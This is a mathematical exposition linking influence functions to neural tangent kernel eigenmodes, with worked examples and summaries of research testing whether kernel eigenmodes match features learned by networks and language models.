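f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ̂)

Suppose the training objective for this linearised model is half the sum of squared errors, plus λ/2 times the squared distance from the starting parameters. The sum replaces the average loss of the earlier sections because it keeps the formulas short. Deleting an example now corresponds to ε = −1 instead of −1/n, and λ is n times the damping for the average loss. Let J be the matrix with g(xᵢ)ᵀ as row i. Then

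H = JᵀJ + λI and K = JJᵀ

JᵀJ has one row per parameter and K has one row per training point, but they have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Multiplying H by Jᵀ leads from one to the other:

HJᵀ = JᵀJJᵀ + λJᵀ = Jᵀ(K + λI)

Multiplying by H⁻¹ on the left and (K + λI)⁻¹ on the right gives H⁻¹Jᵀ = Jᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹. A further multiplication by g(x)ᵀ on the left gives the identity that connects influence with kernels:

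g(x)ᵀH⁻¹Jᵀ = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹

The left side requires inverting a matrix with one row per parameter, while the matrix to invert on the right has only one row per training point. Both sides are a row of n numbers, and we write hᵢ(x) for the i-th.

For squared error, the gradient of the loss on example i is −rᵢg(xᵢ), where rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the residual. The minus sign cancels the one in the influence formula, so the influence of example i on the prediction at x is rᵢhᵢ(x). The influence on the loss at x has one more factor, f(x) − y.

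Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) use the same identity in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* for a network that predicts the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. The algebra holds for any matrix J, so with squared error the kernel form gives exactly the damped Gauss–Newton score of any network, linear or not. Linearity does affect whether the score correctly predicts how the network would change.

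The last step is to expand the kernel matrix in its eigenmodes. Write uₘ(i) for the entry of eigenvector m at training point i. For any mode with a nonzero eigenvalue, the pattern extends to a new input x through its similarities to the training data:

uₘ(x) = (1/σₘ) Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ)uₘ(j)

On the training points this formula returns the original entries. Substituting it into the identity gives

hᵢ(x) = Σₘ σₘ/(σₘ + λ) · uₘ(x)uₘ(i)

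Each mode adds to the score when it has the same sign at x and example i, and subtracts from it when the signs differ. Damping acts as a soft cutoff on the modes, because the factor σₘ/(σₘ + λ) is close to 1 for eigenvalues far above λ and close to 0 for eigenvalues far below it.

### An example with two training points

Suppose there are two training points and the kernel matrix is

K = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

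The two points are similar but not identical. One eigenmode has equal entries on both points and eigenvalue 1.8, so it represents what they have in common. The other has opposite entries and eigenvalue 0.2, so it represents how they differ. Every squared entry is ½, so the self-influence h₁(x₁) is half the sum of the two eigenmodes' weights, and the cross-influence h₁(x₂) is half the difference between those weights. Neither value includes the residual factor.

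With λ = 0.2, the weights are 1.8/2 = 0.9 and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the self-influence is 0.7 and the cross-influence is 0.2. With λ = 2, the weights fall to about 0.47 and 0.09, and the influences to about 0.28 and 0.19. Stronger damping almost removes the mode that distinguishes the points, so each point affects the other about two-thirds as much as it affects itself, up from less than a third.

Suppose the targets are 1 for the first point and 0 for the second, and the model predicts 0 everywhere before training. With λ = 0.2, the trained predictions are 0.7 and 0.2, so the first point's residual is 0.3. Its influence on the second prediction is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the formula predicts that deleting the first point lowers the second prediction from 0.2 to 0.14. Deleting it actually lowers that prediction to 0, because the only remaining target is 0 and the model then predicts 0 everywhere.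 The true change of 0.2 is more than three times the estimate of 0.06.

For kernel ridge regression the exact effect of a deletion has a simple form. Write hᵢᵢ for the self-influence hᵢ(xᵢ). Deleting example i changes the prediction at x by

−rᵢhᵢ(x)/(1 − hᵢᵢ)

*Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) gives an equivalent formula. It is Cook's shortcut for linear regression with hᵢᵢ in place of v. The influence function again leaves out the division by 1 − hᵢᵢ, which would multiply the estimate by about 3.3 at λ = 0.2 and about 1.4 at λ = 2. The first-order estimate is therefore poor when an example largely determines the model's prediction at its own input, and good when many other examples would support the same prediction.

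### Explaining a prediction without a counterfactual

The kernel form also shows why two reasonable attribution methods can disagree about the same model. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, start from properties that a score for the effect of xᵢ on x ought to have. For example, a training point with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other. If one point has no effect on a second, and both affect themselves, the second should have no effect on the first. They prove that a score satisfies this and three more technical conditions exactly when it has the form

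αᵢk(xᵢ, x)

for some positive-definite kernel k. The first factor is the example's importance to the model as a whole, and the second is its similarity to the query. Tsai and colleagues show that influence functions belong to this family. With squared error, αᵢ is the residual and the similarity is the damped kernel, with weights σ/(σ + λ).

Another member of the family uses the undamped kernel k and sets αᵢ = rᵢ/λ. In kernel ridge regression, these scores add up exactly to the prediction, a property that Tsai and colleagues call efficiency. In the two-point example at λ = 0.2, the residuals are 0.3 and −0.2. The scores for the second prediction are 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 from the first point and −1 × 1 = −1 from the second, which sum to 0.2. The influence scores are 0.06 and −0.14, which sum to −0.08. Influence scores estimate how the prediction would respond to more weight on each example, while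 the efficient scores divide up the prediction itself. Anyone reading a list of top-scoring documents needs to know which kind of score was used.

### The weights under different methods

Gradient similarity, damped influence and early stopping all combine the same eigenmodes, but with different weights. Gradient similarity has no inverse Hessian, so it weights each mode by its eigenvalue σ.

Suppose gradient descent trains the linearised model on squared error with learning rate η and no ridge penalty. After t steps, a fraction of about exp(−ησt) of the gap between predictions and targets remains in each mode, so the model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ησt) of that pattern. The resulting sum over modes gives the change in a prediction when example i's target rises by 1. In ridge regression, hᵢ(x) has exactly this meaning, so the two sets of weights are comparable. In a stopped run, the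 effect of giving an example more weight also depends on its residuals throughout training, which SOURCE approximates by averages.

The table applies these weights to the two-point kernel.

| Method | Weight on a mode | Shared mode (σ = 1.8) | Difference mode (σ = 0.2) | Self | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | σ | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Influence, λ = 2 | σ/(σ + λ) | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
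| Gradient descent, ηt = 0.5 | 1 − exp(−ησt) | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Influence, λ = 0.2 | σ/(σ + λ) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Gradient descent, ηt = 5 | 1 − exp(−ησt) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Influence, λ close to 0 | close to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, σ/(σ + λ) is approximately σ/λ, and influence becomes gradient similarity divided by a constant. When λ is close to zero and K is invertible, every mode counts equally and, among the training points, each one affects only its own prediction. Damped influence lies between these extremes, and changing λ can change how training points are ranked for the same network.

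With λ = 1/(ηt), the same match as in SOURCE, the gradient descent weight is always the larger of the two, by at most about 0.2. As the penalty falls or training continues, both weights rise first for strong modes.

Zhang and Zhang used this to track influence during training on handwritten digits and photographs, after flipping 40% of the training labels. Early in training, the most influential images for most test images had correct labels. Mislabelled images became dominant as the model began to fit the noise, and their influence fell again once it had fitted them. The shift from correctly labelled to mislabelled images fits the order in which modes enter, because arbitrary label errors are unlikely to line up with the few strong patterns. The residual factor would produce the later fall, since an example that the model already fits has a small residual.

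### Effective dimension and the number of modes that count

Adding up the weights gives a measure of how many modes the model uses:

d(λ) = Σₘ σₘ/(σₘ + λ)

Kaplan and colleagues call d(λ), the trace of K(K + λI)⁻¹, the effective dimension. In the two-point example, it is 1.4 at λ = 0.2 and about 0.56 at λ = 2. The diagonal entries of K(K + λI)⁻¹ are the self-influences hᵢᵢ, so their sum is d(λ) and their average is d(λ)/n. If a model has 10,000 training points and an effective dimension of 100, the average hᵢᵢ is 0.01, and first-order estimates of the effect of deleting one point are accurate for typical examples. If the effective dimension is 9,000, the average is 0.9, and the estimates are on average much too small.

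The same sum appears in a theory of what kernel regression can learn. In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) scale each target function so that its average squared value is 1, and define its learnability as its overlap with the function the model learns from n samples of the target. A learnability of 0 means the model learned nothing of the target, and 1 is the maximum for the kernel's own eigenfunctions. They prove that the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to n without a ridge penalty and to less than n with one. The total is the trace of K(K + λI)⁻¹, the effective dimension. Changing the kernel can shift learnability from one function to another, but without a ridge penalty it cannot raise the total.

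The population eigenfunctions ψ in this theory are defined for every possible input and depend on the whole data distribution, whereas the eigenvectors of K are patterns over only the training points. Suppose the two points above are the only possible inputs, both equally likely, and a model trains on just the first one with no ridge penalty. The training kernel matrix is then the single number 1, with one eigenvector and a weight of 1. But the population still has two eigenfunctions, one equal to 1 on both points and the other equal to 1 on the first point and −1 on the second. Their eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, half the earlier values, because the population version averages over inputs instead of summing.

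Both functions equal 1 at the training point, so in both cases the model learns to predict 1 at the first point and 0.8 at the second. The overlap with the shared pattern is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, and the overlap with the difference pattern is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. The one unit of weight on the sample eigenvector is therefore split between the two population patterns, and the overlaps sum to 1, the number of training points, as the conservation law requires.

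For larger problems, Simon and colleagues estimate the learnability of an eigenfunction with population eigenvalue μ as

μ/(μ + κ), where κ solves n = Σ μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ) + λ/κ

This looks like the influence weight, but κ, unlike the ridge penalty, depends on the number of samples and on the whole spectrum, and it can be positive when λ is zero. In the example κ is 0.3, which gives learnabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Their total is right but the split is wrong, which isn't surprising with a single training point. The derivation replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones, and Simon and colleagues describe it as nonrigorous. The formula closely matched their experiments on synthetic data and two image datasets, including some with finite networks 500 units wide. In *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) object that the Gaussian assumption probably does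 not hold in practice.

Liu and colleagues bound the prediction error by how far the sample's eigenvalues and eigenvectors are from those of an idealised kernel matrix of the same size. The bound is smallest when the relevant eigenvalues are large and far from their neighbours. Strong, well-separated modes should therefore be similar across training samples, while weak modes may depend heavily on which examples are in the dataset. Influence scores with very little damping call for caution because weak modes then count almost as much as strong ones.

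### Testing the link in wide networks

The kernel form gives exact answers for a linear model. Zhang and Zhang asked when it also predicts the effect of retraining a real network. They studied networks with one hidden layer, trained only the weights into that layer, and penalised distance from the starting parameters. They computed the prediction with the infinite-width kernel and the exact deletion formula, not the first-order influence score. They proved that, with high probability, this prediction comes as close as desired to the true change in test loss if the hidden layer is wide enough. The required width grows at least as the eighth power of the number of training examples, so doubling the data makes it at least 256 times larger.

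Much narrower networks were enough in practice. Zhang and Zhang trained on 5,000 images from two classes, either the digits 7 and 9 or cars and planes, and compared the predictions with leave-one-out retraining. With 80,000 hidden units, the correlation was 0.996 on both datasets. With 10,000 units, it was 0.977 on the digits and 0.968 on the cars and planes. These correlations are far higher than those Bae and colleagues found for retraining deeper networks from scratch, but Zhang and Zhang chose a setting that suited the theory and left deep and convolutional networks to future work.

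They then used the same setting to explain why the usual influence formula can fail even in a very wide network. For a change in prediction, leaving out the factor 1/(1 − hᵢᵢ) makes the estimate too small by a fraction hᵢᵢ of the true change. Self-influence is a weighted average of the mode weights, so it can't be less than the smallest of them:

hᵢᵢ ≥ σ_min/(σ_min + λ)

Zhang and Zhang prove a corresponding bound for changes in test loss, with a small extra term. When λ is much smaller than the least eigenvalue, the bound approaches 1 and the influence formula misses almost the whole effect. In their experiments with λ from 1/16 to 16, the bound followed the actual error rates well. This gives a theoretical reason for the earlier finding of Basu, Pope and Feizi that regularisation makes influence scores more accurate. The result concerns models trained with the penalty, whereas adding damping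 only to the formula doesn't change the result of retraining.

The error also tends to be smaller for examples from dense parts of the data distribution, as Zhang and Zhang show. In the simplest case, c identical inputs share no features with the rest of the data, and each has k(x, x) = 1. Each input then has hᵢᵢ = 1/(c + λ). At λ = 0.2, this is about 0.83 for a single example and 0.10 for each of ten copies. Influence scores are therefore likely to underestimate the influence of a rare document by much more than that of a common one.

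### The dual representation

Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, use the kernel form to compute influence. They write a change to the parameters as a combination of the training gradients, with one coefficient for each output on each training example. The computation needed to solve for these coefficients depends on the size of the dataset and the number of outputs, but not on the number of parameters. The coefficients of the deleted examples can be read directly from the trained model, so fewer coefficients remain to be solved for as more examples are deleted.

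The two representations have the same solution when the loss is convex in the model's outputs, λ is positive, and no training gradient is a linear combination of the others, which makes K invertible. Sun and Valaee derive the method for linearised models, taking the gradients at the start of training.

They tested it on two linearised networks, each with 2,000 training images, by deleting between 10% and 90% of the data or of one class. Once the kernel matrix was in memory, the dual method generally took less time than the standard calculation, and its models were about as close to properly retrained ones. They also estimated the effect of deleting half the data from two infinitely wide networks, whose infinitely many parameters make the standard calculation impossible. The estimates agreed well with the actual changes at ten test images.

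Sun and Valaee trained an ordinary nonlinear network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images of the digits 3 and 8, while penalising distance from the starting parameters. The results depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. A large λ kept the network close to its linearisation, and both ways of computing influence then agreed better with retraining, but test accuracy fell. With a small λ, the network moved away from its linearisation and both methods became unreliable.

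Storage is another limit, because K has a row for every output on every example. Ten-class classification of 2,000 images requires 20,000 rows. A language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens would require 50 million rows for 1,000 predictions. Sun and Valaee suggest that the method may also suit fine-tuning, where the parameters often stay close to their starting values, but they did not test this.

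### What changes under cross-entropy loss

Language models and most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct answer. With two classes, let p be the probability that the model gives to the first class and let f be the log-odds of that class. The residual becomes y − p, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p) instead of 1. Put these second derivatives on the diagonal of a matrix W. The Gauss–Newton Hessian is now JᵀWJ + λI, and the same steps as before give

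g(x)ᵀH⁻¹Jᵀ = k(x, X)(WK + λI)⁻¹

The score now depends on both the kernel and W. Unless p(1 − p) is the same for every example, the eigenvectors of K no longer split the score into separate terms, and the relevant modes are those of W^½KW^½. With more than two classes, W contains a small matrix for each example, because each class probability depends on all the outputs. The exact deletion factor also no longer applies, because the residuals and W change with the predictions.

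The model's confidence has a large effect on the relative weight of the modes. In the two-point example with λ = 0.2, if both examples have the same p, each mode has weight σ/(p(1 − p)σ + λ). Under squared error, the shared mode counted 1.8 times as much as the difference mode. Here it counts about 3.5 times as much with p = 0.5 and about 8.3 times as much with p = 0.99, close to the 9 times of plain gradient similarity. When the model is confident, the loss has little curvature with respect to its outputs, so at a fixed λ the inverse Hessian does less to correct gradient similarity.

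### Are influence functions and top eigenmodes related?

Kaplan and colleagues write that the trained kernel's "spectral geometry determines the regularized influence operator of the linearized network". Lin (2025) takes a nearly opposite view in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, which tests whether the top eigenmodes match features that a network has learned. In the 2026 version, Lin writes that the inverse Hessian "suppresses leading Jacobian singular directions", so influence functions and the top eigenmodes "are not directly related at the technical level". The Jacobian's singular directions are the directions in parameter space that correspond to the kernel's eigenmodes.

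Lin is right about how the parameters move. An example's gradient has a component of size √σ·|u(i)| along each of these directions, and the inverse Hessian divides it by σ + λ, so the movement is proportional to √σ/(σ + λ). This factor is largest at σ = λ and falls for modes stronger than that. In the two-point example at λ = 0.2, it is 0.67 for the strong mode and 1.12 for the weak one, so an example moves the parameters further along the weak direction.

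But an influence score also includes the query's gradient, which contributes another factor of √σ. The weights become 0.9 and 0.5, so the stronger mode again counts for more. Since σ/(σ + λ) always rises with σ, a weaker mode never gets more weight than a stronger one in this sum. The inverse Hessian only reduces the stronger mode's advantage, here from 9 times the weaker mode's weight under gradient similarity to 1.8 times.

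Lin's description also fits the combined effect of many examples. Giving every training example slightly more weight changes each mode's contribution to the predictions in proportion to w(1 − w), where w = σ/(σ + λ). This factor is 0.09 for the strong mode and 0.25 for the weak one. The model has already learned most of the strong pattern, so extra weight on all the data mainly helps it learn the weak one. Simon and colleagues find the same form for new data, with learnability in place of w, so an additional example mostly benefits eigenfunctions that the model has partly learned.

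The statement by Kaplan and colleagues is correct for squared error if "spectral geometry" includes all the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. K and λ determine every hᵢ(x) on the training data. The influence score also depends on the residuals, which the kernel does not contain, and under cross-entropy it depends on the output curvatures too.

Their next step, using K and distances computed from it as a stand-in for influence, is less secure. Distances in K weight each mode by its eigenvalue σ, so they match influence only when λ is large compared with the eigenvalues. Fewer than ten of their kernel's eigenvalues lie between a million and a billion. In K, a mode at the top of that range has a thousand times the weight of one at the bottom. In influence with λ = 1, the two have almost the same weight, as does any mode with an eigenvalue of a thousand. A map built from the top few modes can therefore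 leave out much of what determines the influence scores. With λ near a billion, the map and the scores would largely agree.

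## Experiments on whether kernel eigenmodes match learned features

An eigenmode assigns a number to every data point, and so does a feature detector. A past-tense detector, for example, gives high values to text in the past tense and low values to other text. Lin conjectures that the leading eigenmodes of a trained network's kernel are often patterns the network has learned to detect. If so, researchers could split an influence score into recognisable parts and see why a training example matters as well as how much.

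Kernel theory makes it plausible that kernel eigenmodes match learned features, but does not prove it. The theory is exact only when the kernel stays fixed during training, and the kernel changes in the networks in Lin's experiments, so Lin calls the idea a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture".

An older idea, the empirical neural tangent kernel hypothesis, is that kernel regression with the trained network's kernel closely approximates the function the network has learned. This could be true even if no eigenmode matched anything a person would recognise, because the regression uses all the modes together. It therefore needs to be tested separately from the idea that eigenmodes match learned features.

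### Modular addition in a small network

Lin's first network adds two numbers from 0 to 28 and gives the remainder after dividing by 29, so 20 and 15 give 6. The network trains on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. It has one hidden layer of 512 units, which square their inputs.

The task makes a good test because earlier research had worked out the solution such a network learns. The first layer turns the inputs a and b into waves such as cos(2πka/29), with k from 1 to 14. Squaring multiplies these waves together, which produces waves in a + b and a − b. The output layer then adds waves that reinforce each other only at the correct answer. The features fall into four families, for a, b, a + b and a − b. Each family contains 28 patterns, a sine and a cosine at each of the 14 frequencies.

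The kernel's eigenvalues form two blocks of 56, each followed by a sharp drop and each the right size to hold two families. Lin took perpendicular unit vectors spanning a block and a family, and summed the squared dot products between the two sets. The sum is 28 if the block contains the whole family and 0 if the two are perpendicular. The first block scored 27.54 with the waves in a, and the second scored 26.53 with the waves in a + b. Lin reports that the first block also contains the waves in b, and the second those in a − b. Random vectors scored about 1.8, close to the 56 × 28/841 ≈ 1.9 expected by chance.

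The first block provides little evidence about learning, because it already matches the waves in a and b before training. Lin attributes this to how the network receives its inputs. Part of the kernel contains the dot product of the two inputs, which is zero unless the pairs have the same a or the same b. Before training, the kernel also stays roughly the same when every a or every b shifts by a constant, and waves are the natural eigenvectors of a matrix with this symmetry.

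The second block is better evidence. This network shows grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. The jump came between about epochs 75 and 100. The second block's overlap with the waves in a + b started small and rose smoothly, fastest around the start of the jump. The kernel therefore changed along with the network's ability to generalise. Lin also trained networks on remainders after division by 19, 23 and 31, and each time found two blocks of the predicted size.

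### A one-layer transformer

The second experiment uses the same sum but trains a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs with cross-entropy loss. Such a model uses only a few wave frequencies, which depend on the random seed. In Lin's main run, they were k = 1 and k = 12.

Lin computed a separate kernel for each group of weights, because the groups' eigenvalues differ by orders of magnitude and the largest would hide the rest. With two frequencies, the relevant features span four dimensions, so a perfect overlap is 4. The top five eigenmodes had these overlaps:

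| Weights | Matching features | Overlap out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output and value | Waves in a plus waves in b | 3.86 |
| Input to the hidden layer | Waves in a plus waves in b | 3.89 |
| Output of the hidden layer | Waves in a plus waves in b | 3.90 |
| Unembedding, which produces the final scores | Waves in a + b | 3.97 |

Random vectors scored between 0.10 and 0.16. For the last two groups of weights, the next four eigenmodes also matched a family, with overlaps of 3.94 and 3.92.

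These last two groups are a less independent test than they seem. The unembedding matrix multiplies the model's final activations, so the gradient with respect to it is just those activations. Under Lin's formula, this kernel is therefore the dot product of two inputs' activations, and its eigenmodes are the activations' principal components, computed without subtracting the mean. The same holds for the hidden layer's output weights, apart from a constant factor. A match in these two groups shows that the activations contain the waves, which researchers could have found without a tangent kernel. The other two kernels also depend on how later parts of the network respond to each input, so their overlaps of 3.86 and 3.89 are more informative.

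Lin repeated the experiment with four more seeds. In the run that reached 100% test accuracy, the attention weights scored 3.73 out of 4. In a run that reached 67%, they scored 5.03 out of 8, and one set of modes that should have matched the waves in a + b scored 3.43 out of 8. The conjecture would predict weaker matches for a network that has only partly learned the solution, but four runs are too few to establish a relationship.

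### Grammar in Gemma-3-270M

Lin's third experiment uses Gemma-3-270M, a small 18-layer language model from Google. Nobody knows the full set of features in such a model, so Lin tested grammatical ones, such as whether the model's predicted next word is a noun or a past-tense verb. The data were 1,024 passages of 64 tokens each, balanced over eight parts of speech and taken from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

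At this size the kernel is hard to compute directly. Lin estimates that for 1,000 inputs, 100 million parameters and 100 outputs, the matrix J of gradients would take up 40,000 gigabytes. The Lanczos method finds the leading eigenmodes without storing J or K. It needs only the product of K with a vector v, which automatic differentiation can compute in two stages:

Kv = J(Jᵀv)

Each multiplication by K stretches v most along the strongest modes. With the earlier example's eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, one multiplication increases the ratio of the strong component to the weak one by a factor of nine. The Lanczos method multiplies repeatedly, keeps only the part of each new vector that is perpendicular to the earlier ones, and solves a small eigenvalue problem in the space they span. Lin used 2k multiplications to approximate the top k modes, so 25 modes took 50 multiplications. Lin also rewrote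 the problem in terms of the model's 640-dimensional final hidden layer to avoid working with all 262,144 possible output tokens.

For each layer, Lin computed the top 25 eigenmodes of the kernel for the hidden layer's output weights. For comparison, Lin also took 25 directions per layer from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the model's activations vary most. For each grammatical feature, Lin used half of the passages to pick the best of the 450 candidates and the other half to score it. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

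| Feature of the predicted word | Best eigenmode | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 |

The eigenmodes did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 features, by about 0.03 on average. Lin repeated the comparison on three more random selections of passages, and across all four selections the eigenmodes did better in 49 of 55 comparisons. The advantage is fairly consistent but small, since PCA already does well.

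A high score also doesn't establish what the mode represents. Of the 20 passages that Lin lists as scoring highest on a mode labelled "infinitive verb", 15 end in "to" and most of the others end in "didn't" or "can". The mode could reflect the model's prediction that a verb comes next, or just the last word of the passage. Passages for which the two explanations imply different scores would help to distinguish them, but a sample of ordinary stories contains few such passages.

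### How well a kernel reproduces the network's predictions

In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the older hypothesis about the kernel as a whole. They measured the similarity between two inputs by adding up the dot products of their gradients for each class, then dividing by the gradients' lengths so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself. They then trained a linear classifier using only each input's similarities to the training examples. They trained it on the original labels, not the network's outputs, so any agreement with the network came from the kernel and the shared training data.

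The two models were compared by ranking test inputs by the probability each model gave to the correct class. Over eight combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.70 and 0.88. Without ties, a τ of 0.70 means that the two models put 85% of pairs in the same order. Test accuracies differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. For ResNet18, an image classifier, τ was 0.78 and the accuracies were within 0.3 points, so two models can have similar accuracy and still disagree a good deal about individual inputs.

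Dividing by the gradients' lengths raised τ from 0.66 to 0.78 for ResNet18 and from about 0.5 to 0.81 for the language model BERT. Without this step, the kernel was hardly better than a much simpler one built from the final layer's activations, which scored 0.63 and 0.52. The influence formula uses gradients at their full length, so its kernel is closer to the undivided one and has different eigenmodes from the kernel that gave Engel and colleagues their best results.

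In another test, a tenth of the training images were given a yellow square and a false label, which taught a network to misclassify anything with a yellow square. A test image was flagged as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. The normalised gradient kernel caught every poisoned test image with almost no false alarms, while almost all the final-layer kernel's flags were false. The gradient kernel's agreement with the network's probabilities was lower than in the other experiments, with a τ of 0.64 on clean images and 0.57 on poisoned ones, so a kernel can trace a planted cause without closely reproducing the network's outputs.

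Engel and colleagues also found that the attribution for a prediction came mostly from many training examples that each contributed a little, not from a small group. They warn that showing only the top few examples can mislead readers.

The exact kernel took 389 hours to compute for ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT. Randomly projecting the gradients down to 10,240 dimensions cut this to about an hour and 22 minutes, and τ changed only slightly, to 0.74 and 0.80.

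### A trained kernel for superconductors

Kaplan and colleagues tested both ideas on their network for predicting superconducting temperatures. The network's only inputs are the elements in a compound and their proportions. Its predictions were off by 2.11 K on average, compared with 2.24 K for kernel regression with the trained kernel and 21.7 K with the kernel from before training.

The first two numbers are close, which is good evidence for the empirical neural tangent kernel hypothesis in this network. The third may exaggerate the benefit of training. The average temperature was about 17.5 K, so predicting 0 K for every compound would have been more accurate than the untrained kernel. A better ridge penalty might have narrowed the gap.

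Kaplan and colleagues then subtracted the average gradient and mapped the compounds using the kernel's leading eigenmodes. Two dimensions contained 92% of the variance. They divided the map into eight clusters and chose a name for each by inspecting the 200 compounds nearest its centre. Several matched known families, including the copper-based and iron-based superconductors, but others were hard to name. The clusters' silhouette scores, which are near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, ranged from 0.14 to 0.45. The recognisable families scored higher but were still only moderately distinct.

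They also looked at the neighbours of single compounds and found YbRh₂Si₂ near CeCoIn₅, though the two share no elements. Both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were much heavier than usual, and the training data contained no label for this. The pair is striking, but a count of how many unrelated compounds lie equally close would make it stronger evidence.

In some problems, the relevant patterns are known independently of the kernel. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) examines networks that fit parton distributions, which describe how the constituents of a proton share its momentum. Physics determines which changes to these distributions would affect the measurements. The kernel's leading eigenvectors were perpendicular to the directions of change that have no effect, so they lay among those that do. This is a weaker result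 than a match with individual features, because the network gets no training signal from directions that never affect the loss.

### The loss kernel

A different way to measure similarity is to change the weights slightly and see which losses rise and fall together. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define the similarity of two examples z and z′ as the covariance of their losses:

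K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

The weights w are sampled randomly near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term favours weights with a low total training loss L, and the second keeps the samples close to w*. Bayesian influence functions are based on the same covariance.

For small changes, this is close to ordinary influence. Suppose that each example's loss is roughly linear in the weights over the sampled region, and that L is roughly quadratic with Hessian H. The covariance then becomes

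∇ℓ(z)ᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z′)

Up to a constant factor, this is the negative of the damped influence of one example on the other's loss, with damping γ/β. Unlike the formula, the sampled covariance can also reflect changes too large for these approximations to hold.

Adam and colleagues first trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97. They prove that if two tasks use entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses is zero. In the trained model, covariances between addition and division examples clustered narrowly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. A map of the kernel showed a separate cluster for each task. However, the two tasks also used different input tokens, which could explain part of the separation. Adam and colleagues did not establish whether the model used separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

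They then applied the method to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 photographs. The resulting map separated animals from objects, with smaller groups for dogs, birds and musical instruments. Nearest neighbours with different labels shared a broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings, more often than expected by chance. This structure was absent before training and appeared gradually, starting with the broad divisions.

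Neighbours tended to share colours at low γ and categories at high γ. In kernel terms, a higher γ means stronger damping, which gives the leading modes more relative weight, so this would fit the idea that those modes represent the categories. But the estimates also converged faster at high γ, so sampling noise may explain part of the difference.

Adam and colleagues found an artefact that could mislead anyone using this kind of similarity. Random changes to the final layer's weights raise or lower the losses of all images with the same label together, so the team could recover the labels perfectly even from an untrained network. They therefore ignored links between images with the same label when they drew the map.

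In one experiment, they gave 1,000 training images wrong labels and trained a new network, which had to memorise those labels. The losses of these images varied about twice as much as those of normal images, and ranking images by this variance identified the mislabelled ones with an AUROC of 0.958. The kernel therefore reflected a known change in what the network had to learn, although memorised errors are a much simpler target than a concept such as "dog".

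### Rotated modes, weak modes and causes

Lin's overlap scores for the arithmetic networks compare whole groups of eigenmodes with groups of features. When several modes have the same eigenvalue, any rotation of them is an equally valid set of eigenvectors. Suppose one pattern separates cats from dogs, another separates indoor from outdoor photographs, and both have the same eigenvalue. An eigenvalue solver could instead return their sum and difference, scaled to unit length. If the two patterns are perpendicular, the group overlap is still 2 out of 2, but each returned mode has a cosine of only 0.71 with either feature, and a researcher who didn't already know the features would see two mixtures of them.

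This matters less for calculating influence than for explaining it. Modes with equal eigenvalues get equal weight in the influence sum, so rotating them leaves every score unchanged. But the kernel does not determine how to split a score into a "cat" part and an "indoor" part. The Gemma experiment avoids this problem by testing modes one at a time, but at most 14 of its 450 modes count towards the results. The scores do not show whether the other modes are features missing from the list, mixtures of features, or noise.

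Looking only at the leading modes may also miss much of what a model learns. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) measures which modes are currently reducing the loss. Its measure, spectral position, is a weighted average of the eigenvalues after each is divided by their total. Each mode's weight is the fraction of the loss gradient's squared length that lies along that mode, where the gradient is taken with respect to the network's outputs. In the earlier two-point example, the eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2 become 0.9 and 0.1. With targets of 1 and 0 and initial predictions of 0, the error is split equally between the modes, so the spectral position is 0.5. After gradient descent with ηt = 5, the strong mode's error has almost vanished and the spectral position is close to 0.1.

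Nikolaou and colleagues found the same decline in Llama 2-style language models trained on simple stories, and in models that predict image pixels. Larger models reached lower values, so more of their later learning came from weak modes. The top 25 modes of a large model could therefore miss the finer patterns that distinguish it from a smaller one. Lin's conjecture could still hold, because the kernel changes during training, and a pattern that the network first learns through a weak mode might later have a large eigenvalue.

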